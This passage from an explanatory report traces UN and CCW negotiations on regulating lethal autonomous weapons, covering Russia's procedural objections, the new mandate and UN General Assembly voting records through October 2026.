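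Russia also resisted by objecting to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a wire report that also describes a night spent arguing over a handful of words. The conference finished after four in the morning with the two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that the expert group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

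The meeting's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the Guardian, describes it in its title as a collapse. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does commit states to write something, which the previous one, for a set of "elements", did not quite do, but Russia can still block the text.

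The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more of where states stand, though its resolutions on this subject are not binding. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained. All six are near Russia, and several may fear losing a weapon they could need against it. Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden are on neither list, so they either voted in favour or were absent.

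In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes it as calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

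The same entry lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. That would be a major change for Russia, which voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and resisted binding rules again in 2026. The entry takes its list of sponsors from the record of a meeting other than the one at which the Assembly voted, so the listing may be a cataloguing mistake.

In October 2026 the First Committee went further, with 163 states calling for the negotiation of an instrument. Some observers and former military officials now want willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia. Australia is among the states that have not supported the idea.
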